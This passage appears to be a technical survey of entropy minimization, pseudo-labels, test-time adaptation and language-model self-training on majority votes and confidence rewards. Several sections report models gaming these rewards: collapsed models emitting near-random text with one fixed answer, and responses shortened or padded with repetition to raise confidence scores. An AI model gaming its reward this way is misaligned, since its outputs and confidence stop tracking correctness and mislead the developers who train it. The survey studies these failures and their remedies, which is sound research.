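Unlabelled examples show where the inputs lie but not which class they belong to, so using them requires an assumption that links the two. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), assumed that classes overlap little, which means that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few examples. They measured overlap by entropy, since an example in an overlap could belong to either class. Their method maximizes

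log-likelihood of the labels − λ × entropy of the predictions on unlabelled examples

The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy. If the only assumption about a classifier's parameters is that the expected entropy is some small number, the least committal prior over them is proportional to e^(−λH). Multiplying this prior by the likelihood of the labels and taking the logarithm gives the objective.

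A small example shows what the entropy term does. Half of the unlabelled items lie at −1 on a line and half at 1. A classifier gives an item at x the logit 3(x − b), so its decision boundary is at b.

| Position of the boundary | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Between the groups (b = 0) | 0.19 |
| Through the right-hand group (b = 1) | 0.36 |
| Beyond both groups (b = 5) | Below 0.001 |

The entropy term is lower with the boundary in the gap than in the middle of a group, as intended. But it is lowest when the boundary lies outside the data and every item gets the same class. One labelled item at 1 prevents this, because its logarithmic penalty would be 12 with the boundary at 5. If the slope were 30 instead of 3, a boundary at 0.5 would also give almost no entropy, so Grandvalet and Bengio added a penalty on large weights.

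They tested the method on two overlapping clusters of points in 50 dimensions. Averaged over 75 settings, the error rate was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for a classifier that ignored the unlabelled points and 10.4% for one that had all the labels. The unlabelled points helped most when the classes overlapped least. On photographs of seven facial expressions, with a tenth of the pictures labelled, the error fell only from 53.6% to 52.0%, which is within the margin of error.

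In another test, the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster, so the assumption was false. Grandvalet and Bengio chose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some labelled examples and checks predictions against them. Giving the entropy term more weight made these predictions worse, so the selected values were close to zero, and the classifier did about as well as one trained on the labels alone.

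### Pseudo-labels and the loop

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) uses a simpler method, which treats the network's most probable class for each unlabelled image as its label at every update. This is a hard version of the entropy penalty, since both reach zero only at certainty. If p is the probability the network assigns to the favoured class, the pseudo-label loss is −ln p, and its gradient pushes the logit up with strength 1 − p. Just above p = 1/2, that strength is almost 0.5, while the entropy penalty's gradient is close to zero.

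Lee kept the weight on pseudo-labels at 0 for the first 100 passes through the data and then raised it steadily to 3 by pass 600, so that the network would learn from real labels first. With 600 labelled handwritten digits, the error rate fell by 41%, from 8.57% to 5.03%. Average entropy on test images, a measure of the network's uncertainty, fell by a larger proportion, 64%, from 0.0317 to 0.0114.

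*Confirmation bias* is what happens when the pseudo-label is wrong. The wrong label becomes a training target, training raises the model's confidence in it, and the next round produces the same label again. Take an item for which the model gives the wrong class a credence of 0.55:

1. The wrong class is the favourite, so it becomes the pseudo-label, with a target of 1.
2. With a step size of 1, the update adds 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 to the logit, which rises from 0.20 to 0.65.
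3. The credence is now 0.66, and the next round starts from there.

Suppose the model then learns something from labelled images that doubles the odds of the right class for this item. The last column of the table shows whether that is enough to correct the prediction.

| Rounds completed | Credence in the wrong class | Credence after the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
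| 2 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The evidence corrects the item before the second round. From then on, the wrong class stays ahead and also supplies the next pseudo-label. A soft pseudo-label, which uses the model's own 0.55 as the target, would produce no gradient because the prediction already equals the target, but adding an entropy penalty would restore one.

### Diluting wrong labels and adding right ones

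Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network used soft pseudo-labels, an entropy penalty and a term that discourages putting every image in one class. They tried two remedies:

- **Mixup** blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog" gets targets of 0.7 and 0.3, so a wrong pseudo-label rarely reaches the network at full strength.
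- **A minimum number of labelled images per batch** keeps correct labels in view. With 500 labels and batches of 100, an ordinary batch contains about one labelled image. Arazo and colleagues raised this to 16.

The table gives error rates.

| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
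| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 labels, using pseudo-labels alone may have given worse results than using none. A network trained only on the labelled images, though with more varied distortions of them, misclassified 43.64% of test images. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty in its wrong predictions rose sharply during training, and that mixup reduced it.

They then varied the weight on the entropy penalty, with both remedies in place. The weight on the class-balancing term is constant within each column. Coherence objectives in language models lack this kind of sweep.

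| Confidence weight λ | 500 labels, balance weight 0.1 | 500 labels, balance weight 0.8 | 4,000 labels, balance weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.94% | 23.50% | 7.24% |
| 0.4 | 29.64% | 13.68% | 6.90% |
| 0.8 | 60.76% | 14.72% | 7.18% |
| 2 | 83.96% | 25.92% | 8.78% |

With 4,000 labels, a twentyfold increase in λ raises the error by less than 2 percentage points when the balance weight is 0.8, but from 7.22% to 33.98% when it is 0.1. With 500 labels and a balance weight of 0.1, the same increase takes a useful network close to the 90% error rate of guessing. A confidence weight that works well with plenty of labels can therefore work poorly when labels are scarce. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias grows as labels become scarcer. Its results suggest that most of the damage happens early in training, and extra pseudo-labels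 helped more at that stage than later.

How well the remedies work also depends on the network's architecture. With 500 labels and both remedies in place, a different architecture still had an error rate of 29.50%. Switching off random parts of the network during training and varying the colours of the images reduced the error rate to 10.94%.

### FixMatch: ignore what the model doubts

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined pseudo-labels with a consistency check. The method treats each unlabelled image as follows:

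1. Flip or shift the image slightly and let the network classify it.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, make that class the pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the image for now.
3. Distort the same image heavily and train the network to give the pseudo-label for the distorted version.

The item that began at 0.55 on the wrong class would produce no target, so the loop could not start. Few images pass the threshold early in training, when the network is least accurate. Sohn and colleagues found that they didn't need to raise the weight on pseudo-labels gradually as Lee had.

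With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07%, compared with 49.78% for ordinary pseudo-labelling in the same code. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.97 or 0.99 did little harm, while a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. A lower threshold admits more pseudo-labels but makes them less accurate, so the accuracy of the pseudo-labels evidently mattered more than their number.

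The threshold is not enough by itself. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortions in step 3 with slight ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy also depends on which images are labelled. With one labelled image per class, median accuracy was 78% when the images were typical of their classes, but 10% when they were outliers. An item that the network misclassifies with a credence of 0.96 also passes the threshold.

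### How repeated self-training can improve a classifier

Many rounds of self-training can help even though wrong pseudo-labels can reinforce themselves. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analysed a simple case with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous but agreed well with simulations here. The data form two clusters, one per class. A linear classifier learns from labelled points only in the first round. In each later round, it labels a new batch of unlabelled points and refits to those pseudo-labels, with a penalty on large weights.

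With few rounds, large steps towards confident, nearly hard pseudo-labels work best, much as in FixMatch, while soft labels and tiny steps work better with many rounds. When the classes were equally common, many rounds brought the error close to that of a classifier trained on all the same points with their true labels.

For a squared loss with soft labels, the improvement comes from the classifier gradually turning towards the direction in which the data are most spread out. Each round multiplies the classifier's weight along a principal direction of the data by s/(s + r), where s measures the spread in that direction and r is the strength of the penalty on weights. With r = 0.1, after 100 rounds the weight falls to 37% of its initial value along a direction with s = 10, and to 14% along one with s = 5.

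In Takahashi's data, that direction is the line between the two cluster centres, so turning towards it makes the classifier more accurate. If an irrelevant feature spread the points more widely, the classifier would turn towards that feature instead, much as contrast-consistent probes sorted film reviews by "Banana" and "Shed". The analysis also uses new points in every round, so a wrong label for an item is never reused as that item's target. The first classifier must be at least slightly informative, because a weight of zero in the right direction stays at zero.

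Classes of unequal size cause a different failure. The penalty shrinks the weights each round but leaves the classifier's constant term alone. Eventually the constant can outweigh everything else, so every point gets the same class. Takahashi proposes hardening the pseudo-labels gradually, which offsets the shrinkage, and freezing the constant at the value learned from the labelled points. With both changes, self-training performed almost as well as training on true labels, even when only 20% of the points belonged to the rarer class.

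### Tent: minimizing entropy with no labels at all

In *test-time adaptation*, a trained classifier is given images unlike its training data, such as blurred photographs, and adjusts itself using only those images. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) does this by minimizing entropy. For each batch, it recomputes the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalize its internal signals, then takes one gradient step to lower the average entropy of the predictions. This step changes only the scales and shifts applied after normalization, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Most of what the network learned from labels is therefore preserved and weakly constrains the adaptation.

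| Test images | Error without adaptation | Error with new normalization only | Error with Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| Handwritten digits, after training on house numbers | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

On the corrupted photographs, most of the improvement came from the new normalization, and minimizing entropy added a few points. Wang and colleagues justified the entropy objective by showing that more confident predictions were more often right.

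In the reverse of the digit test, a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers. It initially misclassified 71.3% of them, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%. Methods that could still use the labelled training data lowered the error to as little as 38.7%.

Performance can also improve at first and then worsen over longer runs. *COME* (2024) reports that under Tent the model's uncertainty drops quickly, while its false-positive rate falls briefly and then rises fast. Han, Na and Hwang (2025) observed in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* that models that keep adapting often end up predicting the same class for every image.

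That is the boundary at b = 5 in the earlier example, now with no labelled item to hold it back. *CAMA* (2026) proves a version of this for a batch in which every image has the same most probable class:

1. A distribution with entropy H gives its top class a probability of at least e^(−H).
2. The average probability of the shared top class is therefore at least e^(−L), where L is the batch's average entropy. At L = 0.5 this is 61%, and at L = 0.01 it is 99%.
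3. A gradient step on the logits that lowers entropy widens the top class's lead over every other class, so the images continue to share it.

The predictions in a real batch seldom all agree at the start, but they can favor some classes over others. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) traces collapse to this bias, in tests on medical images and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies another shortcut, in which the model inflates all its logits, making it more confident without changing any answer. In its experiments, collapse was especially severe with weaker models, whose errors make the entropy gradient less reliable.

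### Adapting more cautiously

Many later methods skip uncertain images. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) found that images with low entropy contributed most to adaptation and that those with very high entropy could do harm, so its method excludes the very high-entropy images and gives the most confident ones more weight. However, *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) removed large groups of images, including one that made up 45% of the dataset and had much lower entropy than average, and concluded that accuracy and entropy on individual images may matter less than researchers had thought. If so, filtering may not address the main cause of adaptation's success or failure.

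Other methods change the objective. *COME* minimizes entropy more conservatively, on the grounds that no model should be nearly certain about every test image. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) matches the distribution of entropies instead of minimizing them all. Han and colleagues hide progressively larger parts of each image. They bring the predictions for the different versions closer together while preserving the order of their entropies, so that the model remains less certain when more of the image is hidden. A model that predicted the same class with certainty for every image would not have this order.

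As of late 2026, researchers can explain why entropy minimization collapses and have several ways to make collapse less likely, but none of these methods can distinguish a confident error from a confident correct answer. Whether a remedy uses labels therefore matters for any objective meant to work without them.

| Remedy | Labels needed to apply it | Effect on a wrong pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
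| Minimum number of labelled items per batch | Yes | Correct labels on similar items push against it |
| Raising λ slowly | Yes | The model learns from labels before pseudo-labels count for much |
| Freezing the constant term | Yes, to train the first classifier | Blocks the drift towards one class |
| Mixup | No | Dilutes it |
| Confidence threshold or entropy filter | No | Excludes it while the model is unsure |
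| Updating few parameters | No | Limits how far the model can move to fit it |
| Preserving the order of entropies | No | Discourages certainty that doesn't depend on the input |

Even the remedies marked "No" have settings to choose, and researchers usually compare settings by their accuracy on labelled data. When Arazo and colleagues compared confidence weights, they trained some networks on only 500 labels but measured error rates on a separate set of 5,000 labelled images.

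## Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

A language model can produce pseudo-labels by voting: it answers the same question many times, and the commonest answer becomes the label. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used such labels for reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Treat the commonest answer as correct. Researchers call it the majority answer, even when fewer than half of the responses give it.
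3. Give a reward of 1 to responses with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model to make the rewarded responses more likely, then repeat with new samples.

The method is called *test-time reinforcement learning* because it can train on the test questions without their answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On 500 standard maths problems it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, but on graduate-level science questions it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

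Using agreement among samples as the coherence check also rewards confidence. With many samples, the average reward is the probability that the model gives its most likely answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten answers gets 0.1, and one that always gives the same answer gets 1, whether or not that answer is true. Hedging therefore lowers the reward even when it is honest and coherent, as it does with semantic loss.

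### Three updates from a right vote and a wrong one

In their 2026 study of unsupervised rewards, He and colleagues derive the effect of voting on a single question. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the new model from the current one. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, the best update follows in three steps:

1. For any reward, the best new model multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to total 1.
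2. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 otherwise, so responses with the majority answer gain a factor of e^(1/β) and the others a factor of 1.
3. Rescaling doesn't affect ratios, so the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^(1/β).

With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds by about 2.72. In the table, the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.45. If that answer is right, its column also shows the model's accuracy. The last column covers the case where the majority answer is wrong and the true answer starts at 0.40.

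| Updates | Odds of the majority answer | Probability of the majority answer | Probability of the true answer, if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 6.05 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 16.43 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

The reward rises from 0.45 to 0.94 in both cases. When sharpening raised these probabilities to a power, the true answer became slightly more likely at first, while the least likely answer lost probability. Under voting, the true answer becomes less likely from the first update, because the probability of every answer except the majority one falls by the same proportion.

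After k updates, the odds of the initial majority answer have grown by a factor of e^(k/β), so the model converges on certainty in that answer. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum, but He et al. prove that the model still converges if every update makes some progress and the majority answer never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had stated a similar result. In a check on four maths problems, with 1,024 samples each, the majority answer's share rose from only 7% to 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

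With fewer samples, the majority answer can change by chance. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one wins a majority vote of nine samples 38% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this sampling error from the error that remains when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Their method makes more cautious updates where the vote is sensitive to sampling, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They add that nobody can generally detect the second kind of error without outside supervision.

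The derivation also assumes that the KL penalty is measured from the current model, which changes with every update. A penalty measured from the original model would stop the process after the equivalent of one full update, at 0.69 in the example. But developers use values of β much smaller than 1. He and colleagues tried 0.005, which delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. They attribute this to competing pressures that made training oscillate. A simpler explanation may be that the formula's factor e^(1/β) is then e^200, and multiplying the odds by that number gives a probability indistinguishable from 1.

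### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 maths problems. Early in training, using the voting reward matched or beat training on the true answers across three sets of competition problems. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

The settings He and colleagues tried affected when training collapsed more than whether it did. With 32 samples per problem, training collapsed within 180 updates, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A vote over more samples is more reliable, but it also pushes the model harder towards the majority answer. Splitting each batch into many tiny updates caused collapse within 20 steps, apparently because the votes came from an outdated version of the model. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training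 collapsed after around 1,000 updates, or about four passes.

A larger model followed the same course in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes with a KL penalty of 0.001. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on other competition problems matched that from training on true answers. On the third, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about 75% of the final accuracy from true answers, then fell sharply. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the full reward because the samples for each question agree.

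Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Labels for 1% of the problems were enough to find the peak, which came at nearly the same update on every test set.
- **Fixing the votes in advance.** Votes from the original model don't change during training, so the model can't make them easier to match. Training was stable and about as accurate as with fresh votes.
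- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the samples agreed most, a choice that needs no labels. Accuracy kept improving over three passes and approached that of training on true answers for the full set.

Small training sets also help prevent collapse. He and colleagues trained every run for 600 updates and varied only the number of problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour, whereas a large set pushes it towards a shortcut that works for all of them. With 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from its original version reached 0.057, about half the figure for 512. This may explain why test-time training, which often uses a few dozen questions, looks safer than training on a large collection.

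The time until collapse also varies between models. He and colleagues propose it as a measure of a model's *prior*, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness. Their *model collapse step* is the update at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards agree with the rewards that the true answers would give. Across seven models it ranged from 14 to 195, and models that lasted longer gained more from training on true answers. Measuring it took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs it is meant to predict. Their definition requires the true answers, although they present the measure as needing no labels.

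Developers can improve the prior before training begins. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen models learned general skills in maths and science from few examples, from partly wrong labels and from rewards they computed themselves, while Llama models mostly did not. Llama-3.2-3B succeeded in all three settings after extra pretraining on maths and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning.

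### Rewarding confidence directly

Other methods skip the vote and score each response by the model's confidence in it. The score can be the probability of the whole response, the average log-probability of its tokens, or the negative average entropy of the next-token distributions. It can also be *self-certainty*, the average KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the model's next-token distribution.

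A model can raise some of these scores by making its responses shorter or more repetitive. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so if every token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 100 tokens scores 0.37 and one of 1,000 tokens scores 0.00004. With this reward, He and colleagues saw responses become too brief. If the score is an average over tokens, the model can raise it by padding. For example, if a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 100 tokens of predictable repetition at −0.01 raises the average to about −0.26. The rewards based on average log-probability and average entropy produced repetitive text. Self-certainty and voting declined more gradually.

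He and colleagues thought that averaging over tokens would probably fix the brevity. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems. All four of their confidence rewards were averages, yet responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens after 10 updates to between 731 and 1,049 after 100. When the rewards came from running the programs on test cases, responses still had about 5,300 tokens.

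Confidence rewards produced early gains here too. With the entropy reward, the model solved 16.6% of the test problems after 30 updates, more than the 15.4% that training with test cases reached after 100. Performance then stalled or declined with every confidence reward, and with self-certainty it had fallen to 9.3% by update 200. Jin and colleagues also tried confidence rewards as a warm-up for training with test cases, but found no significant benefit.

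### How training on wrong votes can still help

Zuo and colleagues found that, after training, single responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than a vote among 64 responses from the original model. If voting only strengthened each question's initial answer, the trained model could not have beaten the original model's vote.

Part of their explanation is what they call "lucky hits". On AIME 2024, the vote was initially right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the vote is wrong, a response that matches neither the majority answer nor the true answer still correctly gets 0. If the majority answer has a share m of the responses and the true answer a share c, the share of correct rewards is 1 − m − c, which is large when the model's answers are scattered.

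Lucky hits can't be the whole explanation, because when the majority answer is wrong, the only responses that earn a reward are wrong too. Lucky hits also become rarer as the model sharpens. In the wrong-majority example, the share of rewards that are correct falls from 15% to under 2% after three updates.

A more promising explanation is that training on one question improves answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six problems for which its highest-scoring response was usually wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. These were favourable cases because the model's highest-scoring responses to them were already mostly correct. In a broader test, they trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers were correct, but accuracy on two sets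 of competition problems had improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how this could work. Each update adds up the gradients from a batch of problems, all of which act on the same parameters. They estimate that at ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong votes. The sum of 256 gradients of equal size is 256 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about 16 times as long if they point in unrelated directions.

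On five models from two families, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers, within the margin of error. The explanation was tested by reversing some of the correct rewards. Reversing 20% at random left the update's direction intact. Reversing the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, lowered the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one from about 1 to 0.29. Reversing 31% by that rule made the update point slightly away from the correct one.

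Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes as the reward, for 20 updates of 256 problems each. On 66 hard problems outside the training set, the model's majority answer was wrong before training. After training, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as drawing new samples without training would produce. On the standard set of 500 problems, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting rewards, but to 84.5% with rewards based on the true answers.

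These results are compatible with the later collapse, because 20 updates fall within the period in which He and colleagues also saw gains. They are also compatible with He and colleagues' 25 single-problem runs, only three of which changed whether the answer was right, because a run on a single problem has no other problems to outweigh a wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive updates pointed slightly in the same direction, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. They measured only nine updates, so it is unclear how far this explains collapse after several hundred. They expect voting to fail where many questions lead to the same mistake, as with widespread misconceptions.

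They also disagree with Shafayat and colleagues about using fixed votes from the original model. In their measurements, these votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the correct update. Shafayat and colleagues compared the accuracy of whole training runs, where stability matters more.

### Correcting the votes that do the damage

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on maths problems using true labels, votes, and votes with every wrong one masked. Under ordinary voting, accuracy rose and then fell quickly. The share of correct votes had already been declining before the fall, the same loop as in confirmation bias. Masking the wrong votes kept training stable, which identifies them as the cause, but masking isn't a remedy because it requires the true answers.

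The proposed remedy is to obtain true answers for up to 20% of the problems, which are chosen carefully. This kind of reinforcement learning uses *advantages*. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The value of a label is the distance between the list of advantages calculated from the true answer and the list calculated from the vote.

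Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer. If two of the others are right, the distance is 5.3. If none is right, it is 2.8, because the true answer gives every response the same reward, so the label only cancels the wrong vote. Labels therefore help most where the model sometimes finds the true answer but a wrong answer wins the vote. Using this measure to choose which wrong votes to correct improved accuracy more than choosing at random or by the spread of answers, both of which still ended in collapse.

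Calculating the distance requires the label, so the method trains two small classifiers on the labels it has already collected. Their inputs are the model's internal activations, the lengths of the responses and the distribution of answers. The first estimates whether a vote is right, and the second estimates how useful a label would be where the vote looks wrong. For training, the method keeps the votes that look reliable, collects the most useful labels and drops the remaining problems. This beat ordinary voting on maths and logic across several model families and closed much of the gap to training with all the labels.

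Methods without labels can only look for warning signs. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant each problem's most common answer is and how often that answer changes, and intervenes when correct answers seem about to disappear. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewords each question and takes a vote on both versions. On three Qwen models, its votes stayed accurate, while the accuracy of ordinary voting fell sharply. Rewording can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing, but not a misconception that leads the model to the same wrong answer on both versions.

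### Rewards from outside the model

An outside checker can reject a wrong answer even when most of the model's samples agree on it. A computer can run a program on test cases, check a formal proof, or test a proposed integral by substituting numbers. The result doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and the checker doesn't become less reliable as training changes the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a check to voting, so a wrong majority answer can lose its reward. Jin and colleagues also recommend using checkable rewards where possible and limiting confidence rewards to early training.

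He and colleagues tested a version in which the model checks its own answers. The task was Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model proposed an expression, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. Around update 200, its judgements became less accurate as training exploited its checking mistakes. Accuracy later recovered, with more than half of the rewards correct, and true performance kept rising. Models trained this way solved more puzzles than models trained to be confident.

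The self-check still depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B, which had been trained to follow instructions, improved from just above 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base version learned with only one of the prompts.

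## Keeping answers balanced across many questions

A model rewarded for certainty on each question can still give every question the same answer, as in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed runs. Pooling answers across questions reveals the problem. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the distinct final answers in each training batch and found that the number fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed. A *balance term* discourages this repetition by rewarding variety in the pooled answers.

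### Certain on each question, varied across them

Bridle, Heading and MacKay (1991), in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, proposed training a classifier without labels by maximizing

entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the answers

The first part is the entropy of the model's probabilities after averaging them over all inputs. The second is the average of the entropies computed separately for each answer. Subtracting the second from the first gives the *mutual information* between inputs and answers, which measures how much the model's answer depends on the input. Bridle and colleagues called this criterion "firm but fair".

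Suppose there are four yes-no questions, and the true answers are yes, yes, no and no.

| Probability of "yes" on each question | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

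With the balance term, "yes to everything" scores no better than answering 1/2 throughout. But the answers in the last row tie with the correct ones even though two of the four are wrong. For 20 independent statements, the balance term only reduces the number of tied sets of answers from 1,048,576 to 184,756.

Bridle and colleagues themselves warned that the resulting classes might not be natural ones. To demonstrate this, they gave a network with ten classes 30 points from a single round cloud. The network divided the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points, although the data contained no groups.

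*Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (Gomes, Krause and Perona, 2010) added a penalty on large weights, which discourages complicated boundaries. On a small dataset with three clusters, the entropy penalty alone tended to merge categories, while mutual information alone split the data into too many categories. With the extra penalty, a classifier that started with 50 categories ended up using three.

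### When the true answers are not balanced

Now suppose that only the first of the four questions has the answer "yes". The correct answers have a mutual information of 0.81 bits, but any even split still gets 1 bit. The model can therefore improve its score by changing one correct "no" to a confident, false "yes". Both sets of answers are certain, so their scores differ only in the balance term. Lowering that term's weight doesn't remove the incentive, which only an anchor can outweigh.

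The problem is worst for rare categories. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) considers labels such as whether an image contains a particular object. Even if the object appears in only a few percent of images, the balance term pushes a confident model towards predicting it in half of them.

*Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2022) measured how much accuracy methods with a balance term lose when classes are unequal. The classifiers had to sort 75 unlabelled images into five classes after seeing a few labelled examples of each. Earlier tests had always used equal classes, but this one drew the proportions at random. With five labelled images per class, a mutual-information method fell by 4.1 percentage points to 79.8%, slightly below the 80.1% of a method that classified each image separately. That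 was with the balance term's weight tuned for unequal classes. With the original weight, accuracy fell by as much as 20 points, and removing the term altogether was worse still. The paper's own method reached 82.5% using a different entropy formula, which tolerates moderate imbalance but still resists putting every image in one class.

A developer who knows the true proportions can build them into the objective. The entropy of the average answer equals a constant minus the KL divergence of that average from the uniform distribution, and Gomes and colleagues point out that the expected proportions can replace the uniform distribution. In the example, a target of one "yes" in four would make the correct answers optimal, although the three other ways of answering "yes" exactly once would score equally well. *ReMixMatch* (2019) estimates the proportions from labelled examples, but a developer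 with no labels has to guess them.

### How a common push outgrows sharpening

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 questions with ten options each, and the model ended up choosing the same letter for most of them. Voting doesn't explain this, because it reinforces the most common answer to each question separately.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes the convergence to parameters that the questions share. The theory would also explain why He and colleagues saw collapse only with large training sets. Let z be the logit of "yes" on a question and p the probability of "yes". Each update samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority.

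1. A "yes" earns the reward if at least one of the other two samples is also "yes", which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². For a "no", the probability is 1 − p². The first exceeds the second by 2p − 1, and the average push on the logit is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). It favours whichever answer is already ahead.
2. Each logit has two parts, z = u + cv. The number u belongs to one question, while v is common to all of them and might represent a preference for short answers or for a particular number. The *coupling strength* c, which Ding calls λ, is how strongly v affects each answer.
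3. With N questions, each u receives only 1/N of the training signal, but v receives a contribution from every question. Apart from the step size, a logit therefore moves at a rate of F/N plus c² times the average of F over all questions. The coupling enters twice because it governs both how strongly the questions move v and how strongly v moves them.
4. Suppose half the questions lean towards "yes" by a logit of a, and the other half lean equally towards "no". Their pushes on v cancel. If sampling noise then shifts every logit by a small amount w towards "yes", the average push becomes F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F.
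5. The shift therefore grows whenever F′(a) is positive, which is true while the probabilities lie between 0.21 and 0.79.

Within that range, a small shift towards "yes" strengthens the push on questions that lean "yes" and weakens the opposing push on those that lean "no". Outside it, the effect reverses, so questions with confident answers reduce the shift.

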